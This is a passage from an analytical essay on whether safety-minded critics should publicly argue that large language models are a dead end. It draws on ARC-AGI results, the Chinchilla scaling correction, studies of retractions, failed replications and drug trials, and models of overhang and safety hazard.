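Chollet's criticism probably did not give OpenAI the idea. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023, a year before the prize existed, that his company was working on something similar. Test-time training also came before the prize, which made it popular; two contestants were using it in 2023. OpenAI did take a target and some practice material from Chollet, training o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. By the end of 2025, four leading laboratories were publishing their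 ARC-AGI scores, and Chollet and colleagues suspected that the puzzles had ended up in the models' training data. Gemini 3, for example, used the test's colour code correctly without being given it.

AI systems then began to beat the tests sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted 20 months. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it a little over five months later.

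Much of that rise came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condensing that record when it grew too long. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its weights.

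By September, Astra was doing something similar by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. An LLM was now doing a simple version of what LeCun and Marcus had each asked for. LeCun had wanted systems that predict the results of their actions, and Marcus had wanted explicit reasoning with symbols.

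This history suggests that researchers who hear a good criticism can repair the paradigm instead of leaving it, an outcome the five-premise argument omits. A critic's verdict alone does not help them do this, but her reasons may amount to a list of what to fix.

If a critic wrongly calls LLMs a dead end, her verdict slows progress toward dangerous AI by sending researchers elsewhere. Her arguments, however, help researchers find a better paradigm if she is right and improve the dangerous one if she is wrong. Being unsure whether she is right therefore gives her less reason to withhold the verdict than the arguments.

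### After the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library confirmed that the proof is correct. Aaronson's title mocks "stochastic parrots", a nickname that critics gave LLMs in 2021.

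Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not change his mind about LLMs. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks that no current AI could have done it alone. The proof also depended on Lean, a symbolic system, and on two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but generalised to very little.

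Most critics of LLMs can reply that the systems now succeeding are not the ones they criticised, because developers have added reinforcement learning, search and tools. On this view, the critics were right about the old paradigm, and the laboratories accepted this without saying so.

The reply successfully defends the narrow claim about scaling. Between 2020 and 2024, the GPT models grew enormously, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to 5%. Chollet wrote that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more computing power into GPT-4, and he was probably right. Marcus also predicted in 2022 that LLMs would need explicit tools for reasoning.

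It fails as a defence of the broader claim. An off-ramp leads away from the destination, so a driver who has taken one has to turn back, but the laboratories kept the pre-trained LLM, the transformer, the chips and most of the staff, and added to them. Lean can check a proof, but Claude and Alpöge still had to find one. A researcher who gave up LLMs in 2024 on LeCun's advice would have abandoned the systems that later produced these results. And if every successful addition counts as a new paradigm, no result could show that the old one was not a dead end.

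The remaining part of the verdict is a claim about the limits of LLMs. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI can reliably automate a task if its training covers the necessary knowledge and the answers can be checked. They placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting discoveries "firmly within the realm of science fiction". They also thought that solving their puzzles cheaply would take fundamental science and new ideas, while solving them regardless of cost was mainly an engineering problem. Eleven months later, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within the contest's tight hardware limits, so either the new ideas came quickly or the problem had not needed them.

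The ARC Prize organisation has since revised its view of where LLMs fall short. It now says that the Riemann proof drew on the abilities its third test was designed to measure, namely exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals. Its fourth test, which it hopes to release in early 2027, will focus on what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that need a truly new idea. Several safety-minded critics would put the limit of LLMs in about the same place. One argued on a forum in autumn 2026 that LLMs' mathematical results had all been laborious assemblies of known pieces, and made no exception for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

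Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument soon after news of the proof came out. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky compared the result to a company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. He added that forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035.

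The forum critic replied that LLMs may become superhuman at improving LLMs in the ways people already improve them, but that this leads to superintelligence only if the paradigm could get there anyway. A commenter answered that the same LLMs would also help researchers explore outside the paradigm. The dispute now probably depends on whether they would. No mathematical result can settle that, because the theorems were fixed in advance and a computer could check the proofs, while finding a new kind of AI requires deciding what to look for. Once somebody has built it, though, an experiment can test whether it works.

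These results count less against Byrnes than against the others. His June 2026 comparison of LLMs to chess engines allows for superhuman ability in many fields, and LLMs have not passed his chosen test, which is running a billion-dollar company from scratch. But his claim is little help in predicting what LLMs will do before any of them passes that test. One sceptic in the forum discussion admitted that they would probably have done badly if they had written down predictions about LLMs and mathematics in 2021.

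A critic should therefore be less confident in the first premise than she was in 2024. In the illustrative calculation, the first premise had a 70% chance of being true, and all five premises of the argument for silence had a 6% chance of holding together. If the past two years have lowered the first figure to 40%, the second falls to about 3%.

### Whether the money moved

Four well-known researchers have left large companies to try something else, and three of them have raised a great deal of money:

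- LeCun's AMI Labs, which develops world models, raised more than $1 billion in 2026.
- Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Press reports at about that time gave it roughly 20 employees.
- David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience, as Sutton recommends. Press reports in 2026 put its first round of funding at about $1 billion.
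- Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis.

The first three sums come to about $5 billion. Marcus, a critic of LLMs, put spending on them in the three years after ChatGPT at nearly a trillion dollars. His estimate is rough, and much of the money went on chips and data centres that other kinds of AI might use. But even if the true figure was half that, rival paradigms received at most about 1% as much. Their share may be smaller still, because Sutskever has kept his method secret and it could turn out to involve an LLM. The rivals also have far fewer staff, since OpenAI alone employs thousands of people.

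These companies are not clear examples of redirected effort. LeCun, Silver and Chollet had each favoured their approach for years, so nobody needed to correct them. They are closer to Kitcher's laboratory director, who changes direction and takes the students along. Some of their investors may have expected LLMs to win and put in only a small share of their money, such as 1% of a fund, in case the criticism of LLMs was right.

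Moving $100 million from LLMs to these three rival companies would cut spending on LLMs by about 0.01% and increase the rivals' funding by 2%. If one of the rivals has the right idea, the increase would matter much more than the cut. A critic who wants to delay dangerous AI therefore has reason to worry about persuading investors and gifted students who are already tempted to leave LLMs, even if the main companies ignore her.

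### One more critic

The claim that large language models are a dead end is already public. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI experts for a report published in March 2025. It found that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Two Turing Award winners and a co-founder of OpenAI publicly make stronger claims.

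Another critic's opinion can add little unless it brings new evidence. Suppose the head of a laboratory, having heard all these arguments, thinks there is a 30% chance that LLMs are a dead end, and then another critic tells her that they are. If the critic reached that view independently, and would be one and a half times as likely to hold it if it were true as if it were false, she should raise her estimate to 39%. If the critic has read the same papers as LeCun and repeats his arguments, her estimate should hardly change.

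Explaining why LLMs will fail can help developers more than just predicting that they will, particularly when the explanation comes with a way to measure progress. Chollet published his view of intelligence in 2019, but the laboratories paid most attention once there was a score to beat. A benchmark makes a weakness visible to everyone and lets developers check each month whether they are closing it. A safety-minded critic who believes she knows what LLMs lack should perhaps be more hesitant to publish a test for it than to say that LLMs will fail.

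The forum critic who called LLMs' mathematics unoriginal had hesitated before posting. The critic shared Byrnes's worry that laboratories might lose confidence in their approach and start looking for new ideas. The critic also worried that arguing that the end is not near could weaken public alarm, which might be the best chance of getting strict regulation passed. The critic chose to be candid anyway. Laboratories had already heard the criticism many times, so the first risk was probably small. The second may have been larger, because a legislator unfamiliar with the dispute could easily take "LLMs are a dead end" to mean that there is nothing to regulate.

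## Measured evidence on whether corrections move researchers

Laboratories sometimes change course within a year of a correction. The clearest case in the history of LLMs is about how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Several companies got this division wrong and built models far larger than they needed, though the mistake was within the paradigm and so was not a dead end.

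### Dividing a training budget

Training an LLM takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in the model (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model must therefore train on less text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, looked for the best balance in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted text. They concluded that as the computing budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, so developers should use extra computing power "primarily on larger models".

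Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training text. All three gave exponents close to 0.5 for both quantities, which means that size and text should grow at about the same rate.

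Suppose a laboratory has trained a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and now has 100 times the budget. The two rules give it different instructions at the same cost:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 10 billion × 100^0.73 = 288 billion | 200 billion × 100^0.27 = 693 billion |
| Hoffmann | 10 billion × 100^0.5 = 100 billion | 200 billion × 100^0.5 = 2 trillion |

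DeepMind's existing model Gopher fitted the older advice, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

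### Eleven months

*EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that developers of early LLMs adopted Kaplan's advice. Many also simply copied GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters shows when developers stopped doing this.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
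| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
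| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

PaLM was published a week after Chinchilla, too soon to use its findings. Meta's first LLaMA, released eleven months after Chinchilla, had almost exactly the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Chinchilla recommended. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's parameter count or number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company can tell when it switched to the new ratio.

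Meta soon trained on far more text than the new rule recommends. Llama 3 was the same size as Chinchilla but learned from about eleven times as much text. The rule finds the cheapest way to train a model of a given quality, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users can save money by training a smaller model for longer, since every answer then costs less.

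Developers changed their practice before anyone had fully explained Kaplan's mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way his team had measured short training runs. Developers normally make large adjustments to a model's weights at first and small ones towards the end, and the model needs the small ones to perform its best. Kaplan's team used one schedule of adjustments for every run and measured short runs partway through it, before the small adjustments. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, so small budgets seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

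*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to two other causes: Kaplan's team studied small models and left out embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each possible token. By Kaplan's formulas, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token has 85 million parameters without that table and 124 million with it. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table makes up less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

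Developers evidently found a working model more persuasive than a diagnosis. The correction was also easy to act on. A laboratory had to change two numbers in its next training run and find more text, but it could keep its chips, software and staff.

The correction did speed up capability research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule let developers match the old results with about 57% of the computing power for models the size of GPT-2, and 25% for models the size of PaLM. If the computing power of a laboratory's largest training run quadruples every year, a fourfold saving puts it about a year ahead. The correction sped up research by at most that much, since another laboratory might soon have found the mistake anyway.

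### Two essays by outsiders

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous blogger who takes the danger of AI seriously, also tried to correct the field's views on scaling. In "The Scaling Hypothesis", published soon after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, Gwern argued that as networks grow, they acquire new abilities that nobody designed, and that most laboratories were wrong to wait for better ideas instead of building larger networks. OpenAI had bet on scale, while Google Brain and DeepMind had more money but were less convinced that scaling would work.

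Other companies built models like GPT-3 over the next two years, but no laboratory is known to have done so because of the essay, and they could all see GPT-3 for themselves. One forum writer recalls that Meta's researchers doubted scaling until ChatGPT appeared, two and a half years later, which also suggests that the essay did not persuade them. It may have mattered more to students and investors who were choosing where to go, but that effect would be hard to detect.

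The second essay came from nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous blogger, whose "chinchilla's wild implications" appeared in July 2022, four months after Chinchilla. It drew out a consequence of an equation in the DeepMind paper, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited text. For Gopher, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would still have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. The post concluded that text had become the scarce resource and that developers might run out of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, later refitted the equation. With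 their constants, the infinitely large model would have a slightly lower loss than Chinchilla, but Gopher's shortage of text still raised its loss more than its limited size did.

The case for keeping either essay private is weak if the laboratories already had the information. DeepMind had published the equation, and anyone planning a training run costing millions of dollars had reason to do the same arithmetic. The case is somewhat stronger for the essay by Gwern, who argued for a conclusion that OpenAI's rivals had enough evidence to draw but had not acted on. But that essay could have sped up AI only by persuading someone before GPT-3's success did.

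### Retractions and the research around them

Other sciences offer larger samples. A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper from the scientific record, is about as strong a verdict as a scientist can receive. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retractions in biomedicine and compared about 60,000 articles on closely related topics with similar articles published in the same journals at the same time.

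Retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Related articles lost 5.7%, and the loss grew over the following years. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply than publications. When a paper was retracted for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a journal printing it twice, related articles lost no citations, so researchers were evidently responding to doubts about the science.

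Scientists who stopped citing work related to retracted papers were also protecting their reputations. Fraud reduced citations to related work by 7.8%, while honest mistakes had no effect on average, although either can leave a result worthless. Scientists at companies were as ready as academics to stop citing the retracted papers, but they hardly reduced their citations to related ones. If AI researchers behave similarly, a critic who makes LLMs unfashionable might drive away academics but not company engineers. The effect may be larger in AI because it is an active field, and citations to related work fell by 14.4% in the most active fields, compared with 3.4% in the others.

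Azoulay and colleagues could not tell where the researchers who left had gone, but they found that citations rose 6.1% for earlier papers on the same topic that the retracted paper had cited. Some of those who stayed had apparently gone back to the last result they trusted, choosing something familiar like the researchers who left neural networks in the 1960s.

A retraction can also drive people away from a good idea. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed in *Science* to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and the journal retracted the paper within a year. Researchers then avoided everything in it. In 2007 a group at Harvard showed that some of the paper's lesser claims were useful, including evidence about another way to produce stem cells.

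### When a rival's drug fails

Drug companies are a closer comparison to AI laboratories, because they compete for large rewards and regularly learn that an approach has failed. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in the second phase of human trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, from 1997 to 2014. It measured how often companies abandoned a project after a competitor's drug failed.

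On average, a competitor's drug failure had a negligible effect on whether companies abandoned their own projects. If the failed drug acted on the same biological target as a company's own drug, the company became 23% more likely to abandon its project in a given quarter. If it also treated the same disease, the company became more than twice as likely to do so. If it treated the same disease in a different way, companies did not react on average, because the bad news about the disease and the good news of having one less competitor roughly cancelled out.

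In 2018 the company Incyte announced that its cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target and publicly cited Incyte's result as the reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of its own version, which it had obtained by buying another company for $1.25 billion.

Most drug companies continued their projects even when they were reacting to a controlled experiment. They abandoned about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. If the most relevant kind of news raises that to 2.5%, companies still continue 97.5% of projects that quarter. Companies with drugs in the final phase of trials reacted even less. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals still saved 1,683 quarters of unnecessary trials and redirected more than $2 billion.

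Drug companies have to register trials publicly, and most announce failures to their investors. AI laboratories have no such duty, so their rivals may never hear about a large training run that failed.

### Failed replications

A critic of LLMs rarely has evidence as conclusive as a retraction or a failed trial. The critic is more like a researcher who repeats someone else's study, gets a different result and publishes it, leaving readers to decide whom to believe.

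Such corrections move citations very little. In psychology, *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) examined 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3% of later papers that cited the original also cited the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) found a clearer effect in a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, with an estimated average decline of 14% over 14 years.

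Economists appear to respond even less. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, matched replicated studies with others that had gathered citations at the same rate until the replication appeared. They started from 204 replicated studies, 111 of which had failed to replicate, and found no evidence that a failed replication reduced a study's citations.

Publishing criticism in a leading journal does not seem to help much. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined 56 critical comments in the *American Economic Review*. The comments were cited an average of seven times a year, and the papers they criticised 74 times. Plots of each paper's citations over time showed no visible drop after the comment, even when it raised serious problems. The critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution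 still stood, so a reader who ignored a comment was not necessarily being careless. Robert Moffitt, a former editor of the journal, suspected that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one in passing than write a comment.

Corrections may have more effect when the critic is famous. In 2012 the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman wrote an open letter urging psychologists to check their results on priming, the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour without their noticing. The Replication Index blog post *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) found that citations of John Bargh, the best-known researcher in the area, kept rising for two years and then declined from 2015 to 2018. The post attributes the decline to the letter. But other psychologists were publishing failed replications of priming studies in the same years, so Kahneman's fame may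 not have caused it.

Citations are an imperfect measure of what researchers do. A scientist may cite a paper to attack it, or drop a line of work without noticeably changing its citation count. But if failed replications were causing many people to leave a line of research, some sign of it would probably appear in these numbers.

### When the leader is gone

People who never enter a field also affect its direction. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent biomedical scientists died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked against 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

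After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the increase came from outsiders who had done little or no work there before. They worked on the subfield's main questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge famous scientists on their own subject, not because those scientists were blocking them directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists had sat on the panels that award federal grants, and another three had edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist.

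A correction leaves the leaders in place, so if newcomers to AI are similarly reluctant to challenge OpenAI or Google DeepMind, hearing that LLMs are a dead end may not be enough to make them start something else. They might be more encouraged if a prominent figure such as LeCun or Sutskever left to found a rival company, because that shows a respected person thinks the alternative is worth devoting a career to. The comparison is limited because nearly all of these biologists were working within a settled paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the belief that older scientists are slower to accept a truly new paradigm.

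### What a critic of LLMs has to offer

The table compares the corrections by what they gave researchers and what it would have cost to act on them.

| Correction | Evidence | Alternative | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | A working model | Fully described | Very low | Meta adopted the ratio within 11 months |
| Rival's failed drug trial | A controlled experiment | None supplied | Giving up a project | Exits more than double for the most similar drugs |
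| Retraction | Formal withdrawal | None supplied | Low for the paper, higher for its field | 69% fewer citations for the paper, 5.7% fewer for related work |
| Failed replication | A conflicting study | None supplied | Low | Between no measurable change and 14% fewer citations |
| Essay against LLMs | Mostly argument | Often vague or withheld | High | Unmeasured |

Evidence seems to matter most. Scientists can easily cite a different paper, yet failed replications barely change whom they cite, so ease of switching is not enough by itself. An alternative is not always necessary either, since drug companies gave up projects without being offered one when they had a result that was hard to dispute. An alternative probably affects what people work on next more than whether they leave, but none of these studies measured that well.

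The evidence that a critic's standing matters is weaker. Hoffmann's team worked at a leading laboratory, but that may have mattered mainly because DeepMind could pay for 400 training runs. A blogger with the same results might have persuaded people just as quickly. The *American Economic Review* gave its critics a prestigious platform, and readers still ignored most of them. The events being compared are also very different, and Chinchilla had every advantage at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

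A safety-minded critic usually has few of these advantages. Byrnes works outside the large laboratories, argues mainly from how brains and algorithms work, and withholds his alternative. Acting on his verdict would require far more of a company than changing two numbers in a training run. The ARC Prize gave Chollet a test that anyone could check, and the laboratories responded by improving LLMs.

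These results suggest assigning a lower probability to the second premise of the argument for silence, that a correction would move a meaningful share of effort. The earlier example of a critic who moves 5% of a paradigm's researchers assumed a response about as large as the one a retraction causes in neighbouring research. That is a high estimate for an essay that reports no experiment. If the second premise has a 10% chance of being true instead of 40%, and the first premise has a 40% chance, the chance that all five premises hold falls from about 3% to less than 1%.

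The estimate would be very different for a critic inside a laboratory who has run the experiment and found something that works better, because colleagues could check the result and start using it the next day. But that critic would be publishing an invention as well as a correction, and the invention would probably account for most of the change in what researchers do.

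## Whether a better paradigm means more danger

The fourth premise of the argument for silence is that catastrophe becomes more likely if a better paradigm brings dangerous AI sooner. People would have less time to prepare, but the difference might be only a few days. Early progress can also leave less room for a sudden jump later, and the better paradigm might be safer than LLMs.

### How long the mistake would last anyway

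A critic can bring a paradigm forward by at most the time other researchers would have taken to adopt it without her. In the earlier example, the 45 researchers who left a dead end bring dangerous AI forward by about four months if other researchers would have taken five years to notice the mistake, but by only 12 days if they would have taken six months.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that laboratories stay with LLMs because extra computing power still improves them, and that they won't risk much on anything else while this lasts. If the improvement stopped, he expects laboratories to notice quickly and go through "a few months of confusion" while they try the alternatives they already have. Once one of these worked, he expects progress to continue from where LLMs had left off.

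This argument assumes that progress will visibly stall. If LLMs resemble chess engines, as Byrnes thinks, they could keep improving at mathematics and programming without ever becoming AGI. A company whose test scores and revenue kept rising would have little reason to look elsewhere, so the mistake could last for decades, and a critic who pointed it out could matter a great deal. Alexander also assumes that the right idea is among the alternatives already available. Byrnes expects the successor to work like the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with a person's abilities, so laboratories might try every idea they had and still be stuck.

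To estimate when a new paradigm will arrive, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the chance that something *t* years old ends within the next *s* years is *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*). He counts nine years since the last advance as big as the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of another within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The only fact about AI that the rule uses is the date of the last advance, so the estimate depends on which advance one picks. Alexander's own list of landmarks ends with the reasoning models of 2024, and counting those as the latest paradigm would give a 25% chance of another within eight months.

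Researchers often have the same idea independently. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives a recent example from AI in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He says several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed it even before training GPT-3. It didn't spread at first because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well. So a critic who published the idea in 2020 would have helped the field very little.

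Independent discoveries can still come late. Backpropagation did not become famous until twelve years after Werbos described it. Byrnes cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as simple, valuable ideas that people could have had years earlier. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a long search without success does not prove there is nothing to find. Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude had proved it. The proof supports his point, but it also suggests that such searches may get shorter.

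AI agents that run experiments could greatly shorten the time researchers spend on a mistaken paradigm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. At that speed, a mistake that would have taken five years to discover would take six months. A critic who thinks LLMs are a dead end will doubt that LLM agents can reach that speed. Agents that only refine what their developers already use could even prolong the mistake, by finding another improvement each time progress seemed to be stalling.

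### Overhang

The most familiar kind of overhang, or unused potential, is spare computing power. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. If so, a laboratory that finds the missing idea in 2031 can use 64 times as much computing power on it as one that finds it in 2028. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. Now that they have scaled up, they could train a very large version of the next paradigm almost at once.

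Delay also lets more people afford to try the idea. One forum member estimated in 2025 that renting enough chips to match all the computation a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If a critic brings the idea forward by a year, the jump might therefore be smaller and fewer groups might be able to try the idea.

Christiano's post is about another kind of overhang, which comes from neglected software. An LLM agent is a language model inside a program that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing a file and checking the result. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, the easy improvements to agents would pile up like "dry tinder", and a small investment could later set off rapid progress. Making those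 improvements early would leave fewer of them to fuel a sudden jump later.

He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, progress would later slow by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that an extra day when AI is very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. If work on agents sped up progress by ten days, people would lose ten days in 2023 and regain five later. Each of those five would be worth twice as much, so the gain and the loss would cancel out.

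If *d* days are lost now and a share *c* of them comes back later, when each day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net result is *d* × (*cv* − 1), which is positive when *cv* is greater than 1. The table shows the result when *d* is ten, measured in days at their present value.

| Share that comes back | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
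| −0.5 | −15 | −20 | −30 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.25 | −7.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.9 | −1 | +8 | +26 |

Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for the share of an early speedup that is lost to slower progress later. He said the share could even be negative, meaning that early progress causes more progress later. It must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings every later date forward by a day. He expected it to be above zero in neglected areas, because investment in them can still grow, and well below zero for computing hardware. His reasoning implies a lower share for LLM agents today than in 2023, since companies now spend heavily on them, and perhaps a higher one for a paradigm that hardly anyone is working on. A correction that sends people to a neglected paradigm could therefore be fairly harmless,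 if that paradigm improves gradually.

He values later days more because he expects safety research to grow enormously as AI becomes dangerous, and governments to respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a related argument that slowing AI down also slows safety research, because researchers learn more from studying more capable systems and can use those systems to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still oppose a race to AGI, partly because they think it would make safety research less effective. Researchers also need enough time with each system before the next arrives.

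Christiano imagined a more extreme case, in which people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of that era's slower computers. He thought the world would be safer in that case, because further progress would have required impossibly large budgets and a much larger share of the world's computers would already have been running AI. But he was hesitant about speeding up agents on purpose and thought doing so would be a poor way to make AI safer.

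Christiano was more confident about sharing information. His "wild guess" was that publishing what AI systems can and can't do has five to ten times as much benefit as harm from faster progress. The people building the systems already know them well, so the information mostly reaches outsiders, such as legislators. It also makes developers less likely to underestimate a system and take too few precautions. His estimate covers a critic's evidence that LLMs fail at a certain task, but not a design for a successor. If her explanation of the failure did as much good as the information he had in mind but sped up AI more than ten times as much, the harm would outweigh the benefit.

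### What a month of preparation buys

A day of delay has no fixed value, because it depends on what people do with the day. In Gan's model, danger at any moment has two sources. State hazard is the risk of having AI of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month. Step hazard is the risk of training something stronger that nobody understands yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

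danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research multiplies all later danger by 0.36. If nobody learned anything about safety, the last factor would never shrink. Delay would then only add months of exposure to state hazard, making catastrophe more likely.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much danger a correction adds. Suppose a correction makes this dangerous period start a month early, with a month less of safety research done beforehand. If researchers learn at Gan's rate, all later danger is 9% higher, and a 25% chance of catastrophe becomes about 27%. That probably overstates the added danger, because Gan chose the rate to fit a period when researchers would have extremely capable AI to study. The 25% is the lower of two illustrative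 figures that Gan uses.

Losing a month of safety research matters much less if that research would have been about the wrong kind of AI. According to Byrnes, nearly everyone in AI safety is preparing for dangerous LLMs. If their methods won't work on the successor to LLMs, another month of their research would do little to make it safer, and the loss is mainly a month of work by Byrnes and the few others who study brain-like AI. If most of their methods do work on the successor, its earlier arrival means losing more useful preparation, but it is also less alien than Byrnes fears. So a critic can't consistently assume both that every lost month of today's safety research is valuable and that none of the research will apply to the successor.

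### Reading a model's reasoning

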